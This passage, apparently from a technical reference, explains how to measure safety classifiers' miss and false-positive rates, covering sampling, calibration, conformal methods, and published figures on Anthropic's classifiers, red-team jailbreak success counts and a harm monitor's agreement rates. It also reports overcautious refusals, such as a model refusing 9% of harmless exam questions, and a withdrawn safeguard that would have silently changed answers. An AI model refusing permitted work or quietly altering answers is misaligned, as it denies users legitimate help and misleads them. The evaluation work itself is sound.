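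A good classifier can easily fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 harmful exchanges only 22% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. A larger sample can support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% despite some misses, such as one in 473 harmful exchanges or two in 628. The developer must choose the sample size before seeing the labels, because someone who keeps adding cases after each miss has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad classifier.

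Most of the classifiers tested on public benchmarks miss far more than 1%, so a developer will usually need to estimate the miss rate instead of showing that it is close to zero. The number of harmful exchanges needed for a margin of error *d* is about

*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *d*².

Estimating a miss rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 harmful exchanges. At 0.1% prevalence, that means labelling about 1.8 million random exchanges. The less precise example claim at the start of this reference, a miss rate of 20% with an interval of 14% to 27%, would take only about 150 harmful exchanges, or 150,000 random ones.

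### Why the lowest scores take most of the labels

A developer can avoid some of this labelling by sampling flagged and unflagged exchanges separately. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate how many harmful exchanges the system caught. Nearly all the labelling then goes into estimating how many it missed.

Suppose the million exchanges in the earlier example are typical of a month's traffic of 30 million. Estimating the number of misses with a relative standard error of 10% requires finding about 100 harmful unflagged exchanges, which takes the same 529,000 labels as the calibration test. The two tasks are the same because the O:E ratio among unflagged exchanges is the actual number of misses divided by the number expected from the scores. If the catches are known precisely, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 16% to 22%.

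Stratified sampling reduces the work by drawing a chosen number of exchanges from each score group. The estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to

group size × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the group's harm rate. The square root measures how much the labels vary within the group. The best split takes about 326,000 labels:

| Score | Exchanges per million | Expected misses per million | Labels | Harmful exchanges found |
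|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 990,000 | 99 | 299,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 27,000 | 271 |

An exchange scored 0.01 is about ten times as likely to be sampled as one scored 0.0001, but the lowest-scoring group is 110 times as large, so 92% of the labels still go to it. Even with that share, the estimate of the group's 99 misses is based on about 30 harmful exchanges, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from this group.

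The split needs 27,000 exchanges scored 0.01, which is more than the original million contain but fewer than a month of 30 million exchanges would provide. If the claim covered only the original million, the developer could label all 9,000 exchanges in the middle group and about 215,000 in the lowest, or 224,000 in total. The number is smaller because labelling a large part of a fixed population leaves less of it unknown.

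Accepting a relative standard error of 30% would reduce the number of labels needed from 326,000 to about 36,000. The estimate for the lowest-scoring group would then be based on about three harmful exchanges, too few for a reliable interval.

A developer with a smaller budget can set an upper limit instead. The zero-failure formula works for any rate, including the harm rate in the lowest-scoring group. The table shows what a sample from that group can establish if every exchange in it turns out to be harmless, treating the other two groups' harm rates as known:

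| Harmless labels, with none harmful | Upper limit on the group's harm rate | Upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of such a sample if the true harm rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 57% | 74% |
| 14,978 | 0.02% | 26% | 22% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 19% | 5% |

Three thousand labels without a harmful exchange don't establish that low scores are safe. The miss rate could still be as high as 57%, as it was in the earlier example when the lowest scores were wrong.

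Human reviewers can't practically label hundreds of thousands of cases, but a language model could. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling samples with a language model took about one-fifteenth of the time and less than one-tenth of the cost of human review alone. Experts would still have to check every exchange that the model labelled harmful.

### Methods that remain valid if the scores are wrong

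Some methods use scores only to reduce the number of labels needed, so poor scores make the estimate less precise but leave it right on average. Stratified sampling works this way as long as the developer samples from every group. If 0.1% rather than 0.01% of the lowest-scoring exchanges were harmful, the 299,000 labels from that group would include about 299 harmful exchanges instead of 30. The developer would correctly estimate 990 misses in the group per million exchanges, with a standard error of about 57.

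Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each exchange its own chance of selection, as Pinterest does with its content, and weighting the labels to correct for the unequal chances. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to image categories that make up 0.1% or less of a dataset. The adapted method labels a small batch, uses the labels to recalibrate the scores, and uses the new scores to choose the next batch. An unflagged image's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its estimated probability of belonging to the category.

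Poms and colleagues tested a method that combines calibration with selective sampling, using it to estimate F1 scores for 1,000 image categories. It needed as few as a tenth of the labels that competing methods needed for the same accuracy. With about 100 labels, the estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 7 percentage points. By the researchers' calculation, even a random sample of 50,000 labelled images leaves a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The saving came from using calibration and selective sampling together. With fewer than 100 randomly sampled labels, recalibrating the scores on them and inferring the remaining labels was no better than using the random labels alone.

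The published method is unsuitable for a claim about misses because it samples only from the highest-scoring images, to avoid labelling large numbers of negatives. It starts with six times as many images as the classifier flagged, which in the million-exchange example would be the top 6,000 exchanges. After five rounds and 310 labels, it would have reached only the top 18,000, leaving out nearly all of the group that contains more than half the misses. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may undersample false negatives, but they accept some bias because the restriction greatly reduces the variance of F1. A developer estimating misses should give every exchange a real chance of selection.

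Prediction-powered inference keeps the random sample and uses scores to adjust the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

average score in all the traffic − average of (score − label) in the labelled sample.

If the average score in all the traffic is 0.10%, and the scores in the labelled sample are 0.02 percentage points too high on average, the estimated prevalence is 0.08%. The second term removes any bias in the scores. The variance is

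variance of (score − label) / *n* + variance of score / *N*,

where *n* is the number of labelled exchanges and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Labels alone give a variance of (variance of label) / *n*, so the method helps when scores predict labels well. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled exchanges are independent random draws from the same population, and that the classifier was not trained on the labelled ones.

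Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the number of labels needed to reach a statistically significant finding in six scientific applications. The method used between 15% and 60% fewer labels than the standard approach. For example, it needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In every application, treating the predictions as true labels gave an interval that missed the correct answer.

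How many labels calibrated scores save depends greatly on what the developer wants to estimate. In the million-exchange example, estimating prevalence with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 101,000 random labels, and perfectly calibrated scores would reduce that to about 36,000. For estimating misses, the same scores would reduce the 529,000 labels only to about 526,000. Nearly all the unflagged exchanges have tiny scores, whether they are harmful or not, so the scores explain less than 0.5% of the variation in the labels. Stratified sampling saves far more labels in this case because it changes which exchanges reviewers read.

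Bad predictions can increase the number of human labels needed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance when the predictions are a language model's yes-or-no labels. The grader from the previous section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.97%. At a prevalence of 0.021%, plain prediction-powered inference with this grader would need about 65% more human labels than using human labels alone, even with unlimited machine labels, because the grader's false positives add more noise than its correct answers remove.

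The method that Fiedler found more dependable, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), avoids this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. In this example the best weight is about 0.36, compared with 1 in the plain method, and the developer would need almost 30% fewer human labels than with no predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. But a developer who has found only a few harmful exchanges can't estimate the best weight well, and the usual intervals also become unreliable because they rely on a normal approximation.

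### Methods whose answer depends on the scores

A developer would need far fewer labels if they labelled only the middle group and took the lowest-scoring group's 99 expected misses directly from the scores. About 2,200 labels would then give the same apparent precision as 326,000. But because scores replace labels in the lowest group, the estimate would be the same whether that group actually contained 99 misses or 990. The result is therefore only as good as the evidence that the lowest scores are right.

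*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) studies a less extreme case. It compares a classifier's error rates between groups of people, which takes more labels than measuring one rate. In its example, 20% of cases are positive, 20% of people belong to the smaller group, and the classifier misses 5% of positive cases in one group and 10% in the other. Measuring that gap to within one percentage point takes at least 96,000 labels. If only 0.1% of cases were positive and the other figures stayed the same, a developer comparing miss rates between two languages would need about 19 million labels.

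Ji and colleagues use a small labelled sample to fit a calibration curve for each group, then apply the curves to all the unlabelled cases. With 200 labels, their method reduced the average error in the estimated gap between men and women on one income dataset from 16.3 percentage points to 4.3. But each curve has only three adjustable parameters, so it may not fit the real relation between scores and outcomes, and more unlabelled data would not remove the resulting bias. In their tests, the intervals became overconfident as the number of labels increased, probably because of this bias.

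Semi-supervised evaluation uses both labelled and unlabelled cases. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) runs several classifiers on the same cases and models their scores as a mixture of two distributions, one for each true class. The method alternates between estimating each unlabelled case's probability of belonging to each class and re-estimating the two distributions. It then calculates each classifier's performance from those probabilities. The raw scores do not have to be calibrated, but the unlabelled cases must come from the same population as the labelled ones, and the two fitted distributions must correspond to the true classes.

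Shanmugam and colleagues tested this on tasks that included detecting toxic comments, predicting hospital admissions and classifying molecules. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, their estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone. Their estimates of expected calibration error were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, about as accurate as estimates from 539 labels would be. The advantage shrank with more labels, from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. It was smallest for a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, where the estimates were off by 8.5 points.

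None of these tests closely matched the conditions of a safety classifier. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1,000 unlabelled exchanges would contain about one harmful exchange, and the 20 labelled ones would probably contain none. More unlabelled traffic would help only if harmful exchanges received clearly different scores from harmless ones. A mixture model would count harmful exchanges as harmless if every classifier scored them close to 0, and these are the misses that matter most. The method is better suited to quickly comparing several classifiers than to setting an upper limit on misses.

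### Related exchanges

The zero-failure formula assumes independent cases. Suppose 299 harmful exchanges come from three people, who each sent about 100 versions of one request, and the classifier either catches all the versions of a request or misses them all. The developer has in effect tested only three cases, and catching all three supports a claim that the miss rate is below 63%, rather than below 1%.

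Usually the relation is weaker. If each account contributes *k* harmful exchanges, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same account, the number of exchanges needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*.

With ten exchanges per account and a correlation of 0.1 between exchanges from the same account, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9, so estimating a 5% miss rate takes about 3,470 harmful exchanges instead of 1,825.

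If the developer draws individual exchanges at random from all of September's traffic, related exchanges do not invalidate an interval for September. They matter if the developer samples whole accounts or days, or extends the claim to October, when different people may be running different attacks. In those cases, the developer can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole accounts or groups of similar requests.

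### Repeated tests

A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of catching all of 299 harmful exchanges. If the developer draws a fresh sample each month and reports the first one without a miss, the chance of passing is 22% within five months and 40% within ten. The developer can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts in advance and making each one stricter. With five attempts, the chance of passing such a classifier must be cut from 5% to 1% per attempt, which takes 459 harmful exchanges without a miss.

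Reusing labels causes a similar problem. If a developer tries several thresholds on one labelled sample and reports the best result, that result will tend to look better than the classifier's performance on new traffic. The same is true if the developer retrains the classifier on its misses and then tests it on the same exchanges. The labels that support the final claim should come from a sample that wasn't used to choose the threshold or train the classifier.

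### Why red-team examples cannot replace a random sample

Developers often have thousands of harmful examples from red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards. Using these examples would avoid the search for rare harmful exchanges in real traffic, but the formulas above would then not apply to that traffic. If a classifier catches all 299 harmful examples drawn at random from a red-team collection, the developer can claim a miss rate below 1% only for that collection.

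A larger collection doesn't solve this, because miss rates differ so much between types of attack. If harmful traffic were half known jailbreaks and half attacks spread over several turns, the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested would miss about 14% of it. Testing the probe on 10,000 jailbreak prompts would give a very narrow interval around 2.4%, its miss rate on jailbreaks, and that interval would exclude the true overall rate. Red-team data can also overstate the miss rate, because red-teamers may write harder attacks than most users do. The basic form of prediction-powered inference can't correct these errors by combining red-team labels with scores from real traffic, because it requires both to come from the same population.

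Red-team examples can still help estimate the miss rate if the developer measures it separately for each type of attack and weights the results by how common each type is in real traffic. This assumes that users' attacks of each type are about as hard to detect as the red team's. The developer also needs a random sample of traffic to find out how common each type is, and that sample has to include attacks the classifier missed.

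## Why a population error rate does not settle a single decision

Suppose 100 of 1,000 exchanges are harmful. Classifier C scores every exchange 0.1. Classifier D scores 200 exchanges 0.5, including all the harmful ones, and gives the other 800 a score of 0. Both are perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the exchanges that C scores 0.1 are harmful, as are half of those that D scores 0.5 and none of those it scores 0. Yet no exchange gets the same score from both.

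D separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones and C does not, so a developer could simply trust D. But equally good classifiers can disagree too. Suppose classifier E also scores 200 exchanges 0.5 and the rest 0, and its 200 contain the same harmful exchanges but different harmless ones:

| Exchanges | Number | Score from C | Score from D | Score from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
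| Harmless, flagged only by D | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless, flagged only by E | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, flagged by neither | 700 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, D and E both have a miss rate of 0, a false-positive rate of 11.1% and a precision of 50%. Any error-rate claim would be the same for both, but they have no false alarms in common. Whether the system blocks a particular harmless user may depend only on which one the developer deployed.

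### The reference class problem

A calibrated score of 0.5 means that half of all exchanges with that score are harmful. Each exchange also belongs to other groups, such as exchanges in Polish or toxicology questions from new accounts, and the harm rate may differ in each. Which group's rate applies to a single case is a question philosophers call the reference class problem.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is the share of his other exams that he has failed, and another is the share of other students who failed statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ. Matching Karl to others on more characteristics doesn't show which is right, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare him with, until only Karl is left.

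The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the problem to attack a common claim about fairness, that a score calibrated within groups means the same thing for everyone. In her invented example, everyone has a risk score of 8 out of 10. They fall into eight equally large groups by race, age and sex. One of them is Emily, a white woman aged 20:

| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome |
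|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and by both combined. A tester who checked only those groups would conclude that Emily's score means 80%. Hu argues that calibration within a group is informative about Emily's own probability only if that group is the right one for her, and that calibration cannot show which group is right. The 70% figure uses the most information in the table, but Emily has characteristics that are not in the table.

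Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. This standard is stricter than a fair test would be, since nobody could identify those cases without seeing the outcomes. But Emily's sex is known in advance, so the difficulty with her case remains.

Error rates vary between groups in the same way. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers, which blocked information about chemical weapons, on chemistry questions from two public tests. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on the much harder questions from GPQA. The researchers suggest that judging complex technical content may take more expertise than the classifier had, and they found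 that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

If one chemistry question in a hundred were as hard as GPQA's and the rest resembled MMLU's, the overall false-positive rate would be about 1.75%. That figure would be accurate for the population but badly misleading for a research chemist, who asks hard questions more often.

### Dawid on individual risk

Dawid compares two ways of connecting individual probabilities with group frequencies. The group-to-individual approach starts with frequencies and tries to derive a probability for one case, so it runs into the reference class problem. The individual-to-group approach starts with a probability for each case and tests those probabilities on groups. The tester can select groups, such as all Tuesdays that followed two rainy days, using any information the forecaster had, but not the outcomes being forecast.

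Under the second approach, if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases increases. This means that group frequencies almost determine the individual probabilities.

The result holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass the calibration test, so the result does not fix the probability for any particular case. There is also no general method for finding forecasts that are sure to pass.

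The right probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster with more information will give different forecasts, which average out to the less informed ones. For example, classifier D's scores average 0.1 over the exchanges that classifier C scores 0.1. With complete information, every probability might be 0 or 1. A score between 0 and 1 can still be valid, but it partly reflects information the classifier lacks.

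A wide margin of error does not solve the problem either. Dawid criticises researchers who calculated such margins for a card player with a 75% chance of winning each deal. They gave a 95% interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals and 12% to 99% for a single deal. The player either wins or loses a single deal, so an interval for the success rate makes no sense. The same objection applies to an interval for whether one exchange is harmful.

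Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, but he keeps the idea of individual risk as a forecaster's informed judgement. Others can trust that judgement to the extent that the forecaster's forecasts match outcomes over many cases. He also accepts that a forecaster may deliberately use only a few characteristics, which makes the forecasts less specific to the person but easier to validate.

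### Reconciling two classifiers

Disagreements like the one between C and D need not be permanent. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that when two models often disagree, data on outcomes can prove at least one of them wrong and improve it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the cases where the models' predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance, and divide them according to which model's prediction is higher.
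2. In each of the two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. Find the largest error, measured as the squared gap times the group's share of all cases, and shift that model's predictions for the group to close the gap.
4. Repeat until the models disagree on less than a chosen share of cases.

For C and D, the largest error is on the 200 exchanges that D scores 0.5, where C's scores average 0.1. The procedure raises C's scores there to 0.5, then lowers its scores for the other 800 to 0. C now matches D, and its Brier score has fallen from 0.09 to 0.05.

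The procedure must end because every correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot fall below 0. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on a share α of cases. One of the two groups then contains at least α/2 of all cases, and at least one model's average prediction there is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round the corrections, which halves the guaranteed improvement.

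Reconciliation makes two classifiers agree, but the scores they agree on can still be wrong. D and E disagree only about 200 harmless exchanges, and the procedure lowers the wrong scores to 0. The classifiers then agree on every exchange, and their Brier scores fall from 0.05 to 0.025. But both still give the 100 harmful exchanges a score of 0.5, even though all the exchanges that still have that score are harmful. Adding up the scores would give an estimate of 50 harmful exchanges instead of 100. A developer who reconciles two classifiers therefore has to recalibrate them before using their scores to estimate error rates.

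Roth and colleagues call the amount of data needed remarkably small because it does not depend on the models' complexity. It grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. That expression equals ten billion for agreement to within one percentage point on 99% of cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer cases may be enough in practice. But one percentage point is far too coarse for the lowest scores, on which estimates of misses depend.

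The two parties must also accept the same labels. If a developer and a critic define harm differently, the procedure has no agreed outcomes for correcting either model.

Two models will still disagree about some cases after they are reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom this happens. They can say nothing about his true probability, but they argue that such people are few enough for an institution to send their cases to experts or use whichever prediction favours them. But 1% of a million exchanges is 10,000, which is ten times the number of harmful exchanges if prevalence is 0.1%.

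### Stronger forms of calibration

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, would have exposed the problem with Emily's score if the tester had included sex among the groups. According to Roth and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of groups. But someone has to choose the groups, and multicalibrated models can still disagree about individuals. If every language had the same mix of the four kinds of exchange in the first table, D and E would both be calibrated in every language but still flag different harmless users. Strong calibration, which requires calibration for every combination of characteristics, cannot be achieved for text.

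*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) describes a way to seek a guarantee for each case by making the forecasts partly random. Each forecast is a probability distribution over a quantity, such as a customer's creditworthiness. To make one, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.3, training pushes it to issue a distribution with 30% of its probability below the actual outcome. Over repeated draws for the same customer, the outcome should fall below the forecast's median half the time, whereas an ordinary forecaster could set the median too high for that customer every time.

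One of their examples is a bank that gains 1 from approving a qualified customer and loses 3 from approving an unqualified one. If its forecasts are calibrated on average and its applicants are typical, at most 25% of its approvals go to unqualified customers. This guarantee fails if the applicants are mainly people the bank overrates. With individual calibration, it holds no matter who applies. In simulations, forecasters trained for individual calibration earned the bank less when customers applied at random, but more when customers exploited its mistakes.

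The idea is attractive for safety classifiers because people who try to get past them resemble those strategic customers, but Zhao and colleagues cover only numerical outcomes and leave yes-or-no labels as an open problem. Their method also tends to make forecasts vaguer, and averaging several random forecasts for the same case destroys the guarantee. A safety classifier that worked this way might block a request once and allow it the next time, which would reward users for trying again. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no test on a finite dataset can reliably confirm that a forecaster without randomness is individually calibrated.

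### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a model on half the labelled data, measures its errors on the other half, and makes each interval wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

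The 95% guarantee is an average over cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. For a safety classifier, the average can be even less informative. If fewer than 5% of cases are harmful, a system that always answers "harmless" meets the 95% guarantee.

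*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of error, including the false-negative rate. It chooses a threshold that keeps the expected error below a limit. Suppose a developer has 299 harmful exchanges, drawn at random from real traffic, and wants a miss rate of at most 1%. The method selects the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (299 + 1) ≤ 0.01,

which allows two misses in the sample.

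"Expected" here means averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn and over future exchanges. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise defines the risk being controlled as the expected value of a loss. If no two exchanges have the same score, a threshold chosen this way has about a 42% chance of having a true miss rate above 1%. A threshold low enough to catch all 299 would reduce that chance to 5%. Neither threshold guarantees anything about the next harmful exchange.

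The original method also requires an error measure that never increases as the system flags more. Misses qualify, but precision does not because it can rise or fall as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that such measures can still be controlled if the labelled sample is large relative to the number of thresholds considered, though the guarantee remains an average.

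### Why no method can guarantee every case

Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that predict a numerical outcome with an interval. If the interval must contain the true outcome with 95% probability for every individual case, whatever the population is like, then it must be infinitely wide on average at almost every case, except those that can recur exactly. Without assumptions about the population, the outcome could change suddenly at the very case in question, and earlier cases would not reveal it.

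Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. They prove that no method can do essentially better than demanding 99.5% coverage overall, which usually makes the intervals far too wide. If groups can be as small as 1%, the overall coverage demanded rises to 99.95%. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, such as patients similar to the one being treated.

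In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studies intervals for the probability that a yes-or-no label is "yes". The intervals must contain the true probability in 95% of cases on average, a weaker requirement than a guarantee for each case. Even so, their width cannot shrink towards zero as the data grow unless nearly all the true probabilities are 0 or 1. If every exchange had a 50% chance of being harmful, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 95 percentage points, even with unlimited labels. If every exchange had a 0.1% chance, the average width would be at least one percentage point, ten times the probability itself.

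Assumptions can remove these limits. The usual one is that similar cases have similar probabilities, so each provides evidence about the others. But this is hard to check for text, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits as fundamental for methods that make no assumptions about the population.

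### The case for relying on group frequencies

None of these results gives a developer a better number to act on. Dawid himself writes that there can be no dispute about the practical value of frequencies among people "like" the individual. The main alternative is expert judgement, and he notes that practitioners are often very confident in judgements that turn out to be far from valid. Anyone deciding whether to trust a reviewer would also have to look at the reviewer's record over many cases.

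Group frequencies also lead to the best decisions that the available information allows. Suppose that each missed harmful exchange counts as a loss of 4 and each blocked harmless one as a loss of 1, so that blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. A developer who has only classifier C should block nothing, since the loss is then 100 × 4 = 400, compared with 900 for blocking everything. With classifier D, the developer should block the 200 exchanges scored 0.5, which reduces the loss to 100. Blocking nothing was still the right decision when only C's scores were available.

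This argument is a convincing defence of a policy. It supports a claim such as "half of the exchanges with this score are harmful", but not the claim that a particular user did something harmful.

Safety classifiers also differ from most examples in this literature in that better information is often easy to get. Nobody can find out today whether Karl will fail next week, but a reviewer can usually read a flagged exchange and judge it. The judgement may be wrong, and some harm depends on intentions that the text does not reveal. Still, when a decision about one exchange matters, reading it will usually help more than refining the estimated probability that it is harmful.

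### Blocking, appeals and severe harms

A score may justify withholding one response, because a wrong block often does the user little harm. Suspending an account is more serious, and errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a system suspends anyone with three flags in ten questions. If each of a user's harmless questions has a 1.5% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of a wrongful suspension is about 0.04%. If each has a 26% chance, as for the harder chemistry questions, the chance of a wrongful suspension is about 50%. A low average false-positive rate therefore cannot justify automatic suspensions. The developer should check false-positive rates among the users most likely to be flagged, and have someone read the exchanges before suspending an account.

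The same gap appears when a developer has to defend a single decision. In a discussion below her post on multicalibration, Jessica Hullman remarks that calibration research misses what matters for many practical decisions, such as showing that no one was negligent in a specific case. A low miss rate shows that a system usually works, but not that the developer responded properly when, for example, a reviewer had already seen warnings about the account.

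An appeal can challenge either the classifier's verdict on one exchange or its treatment of a whole group. Dawid's discussion of parole suggests a sensible rule for appeals against a single verdict. If an institution bases its decisions on a fixed set of characteristics, a person may appeal because it left out something relevant, but has to make the case for considering it. For example, a user might show that a flagged question came from a published safety manual. Whether that matters depends on the policy, since some developers block certain topics whatever the user's purpose.

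Roth and colleagues propose "contestable" models for handling complaints about groups. Anyone can name a group for which the model's average prediction seems wrong. If the group is large enough and labelled data confirm a substantial gap, the model's predictions for that group change. Research chemists could use this process to show that a classifier scores their questions too highly. A single user could not, because the process rejects groups that are too small. Developers therefore need both individual and group appeals. Neither will reveal misses, because users rarely complain that a system failed to block them.

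When a single miss could cause severe harm, the number of attempts matters as much as the miss rate. If a classifier has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful exchange, the chance of at least one miss is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Users who learn from each failure will probably succeed sooner. Giving people like Kasey the benefit of the doubt also becomes harder to defend, because a mistake would harm other people.

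Keeping the chance of any miss below 5% over 1,000 harmful attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.005%. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the classifier on about 58,000 randomly drawn harmful exchanges with no misses. Few developers could collect that many examples of a very rare harm, so most would need protection that does not depend on the classifier's measured error rate, such as a main model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

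## What published error rates support

Developers publish many numbers about their classifiers, but few are miss rates in real traffic. Some are flag rates, some measure recall on deliberately difficult prompts, and some count how many flags reviewers confirmed. A complete error-rate claim includes the error, the target population, the period, the reference label and the uncertainty. Most of the figures below lack at least two of these, though several still support a narrower claim.

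### Flag rates and fallbacks

Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newer classifier system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In this shadow deployment, the system scored traffic without acting on the result. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for an earlier generation.

Like any flag rate, the new figure puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, here about 0.05%, but doesn't measure the miss rate. If 100 of every million queries were harmful, the 500 flags per million could have included all 100 or none of them.

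The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a production flag rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, but 87% lower than 0.38%. Two intermediate systems had lower flag rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The evidence about missed harm comes from adversarial testing, which counted attacks that drew detailed answers to most of eight test questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. The new system's rate is much lower, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and testers found 14 attacks in total, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of them was on the new system. Both rates are also per attempt by paid testers, so they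 cannot be converted into the share of harmful traffic that gets through.

The 85% cut in Fable 5's biology fallbacks is also a change in a flag rate. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the original classifier probably missed little, but we can't infer from this how much the new one misses.

Anthropic could measure the change without searching all its traffic. For every 1,000 requests that triggered a fallback before the August 2026 update, about 850 no longer do, and any harmful request that the old classifier caught and the new one misses must be among them. Reviewers could label a random sample of this group, but the sample would need to be large. Even 299 harmless requests in a row would only show that fewer than 1% of the group is harmful. As many as 8 of the 850 could still be harmful, which would be 40% of the harmful requests the old classifier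 caught if it had caught 20.

Flag rates also vary greatly with the population. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test. Since exam questions are presumably harmless, that 9% is close to a false-positive rate for people who ask such questions. Anthropic might count fewer of these refusals as errors, because its policy deliberately blocks some legitimate biology questions.

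Another Fable 5 safeguard, later withdrawn, would have silently changed some answers about AI development. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% or more of their traffic.

### Agreement with a costlier classifier

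Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked Claude to assess many conversations for harm immediately after it responds. Business Today reports that the assessment can include a harm category and a priority level, that users do not see it, and that it only marks conversations for further investigation. On Fable 5, this monitor detects 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its reported false-positive rate is 1%.

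The 78% measures agreement between two systems. It equals the monitor's recall only if the more expensive classifier catches every harmful conversation and flags nothing else. Suppose that classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and the monitor finds 78% of those, which is 62% of all harmful conversations. The monitor may also find some of the 20% that the more expensive classifier missed, so its recall lies between 62% and 82%. If the more expensive classifier catches only half of all harmful conversations, the range widens to between 39% and 89%. Recall is more likely to be near the lower end if both systems tend to miss the same conversations.

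False flags by the costlier classifier add further uncertainty. If 20 of every 100 conversations it flags are harmless, and the monitor flags 78 of the 100, the monitor's detection rate depends on how many of the harmless ones it flags. If it flags none of them, it has found 78 of the 80 harmful conversations, or 97.5%. If it flags all 20, it has found only 58, or 72.5%.

Because harmful conversations are rare, even a false-positive rate of 1% can make most flags false. In a million conversations of which 0.1% are harmful, a classifier with 78% recall would correctly flag 780 and falsely flag 9,990, so its precision would be about 7%. If 1% were harmful, precision would be about 44%. Low precision is much less of a problem for a monitor that only selects conversations for another check than for one that blocks responses.

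This calculation takes "false-positive rate" to mean the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags. Some people use the term for the share of flags that are wrong, in which case precision would be 99%. Business Today gives the 1% in the same sentence as the 94%, so the 1% may also apply only to high-priority conversations. Published counts for all four combinations (flagged or not, harmful or not) would settle both questions.

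### Recall on deliberately difficult prompts

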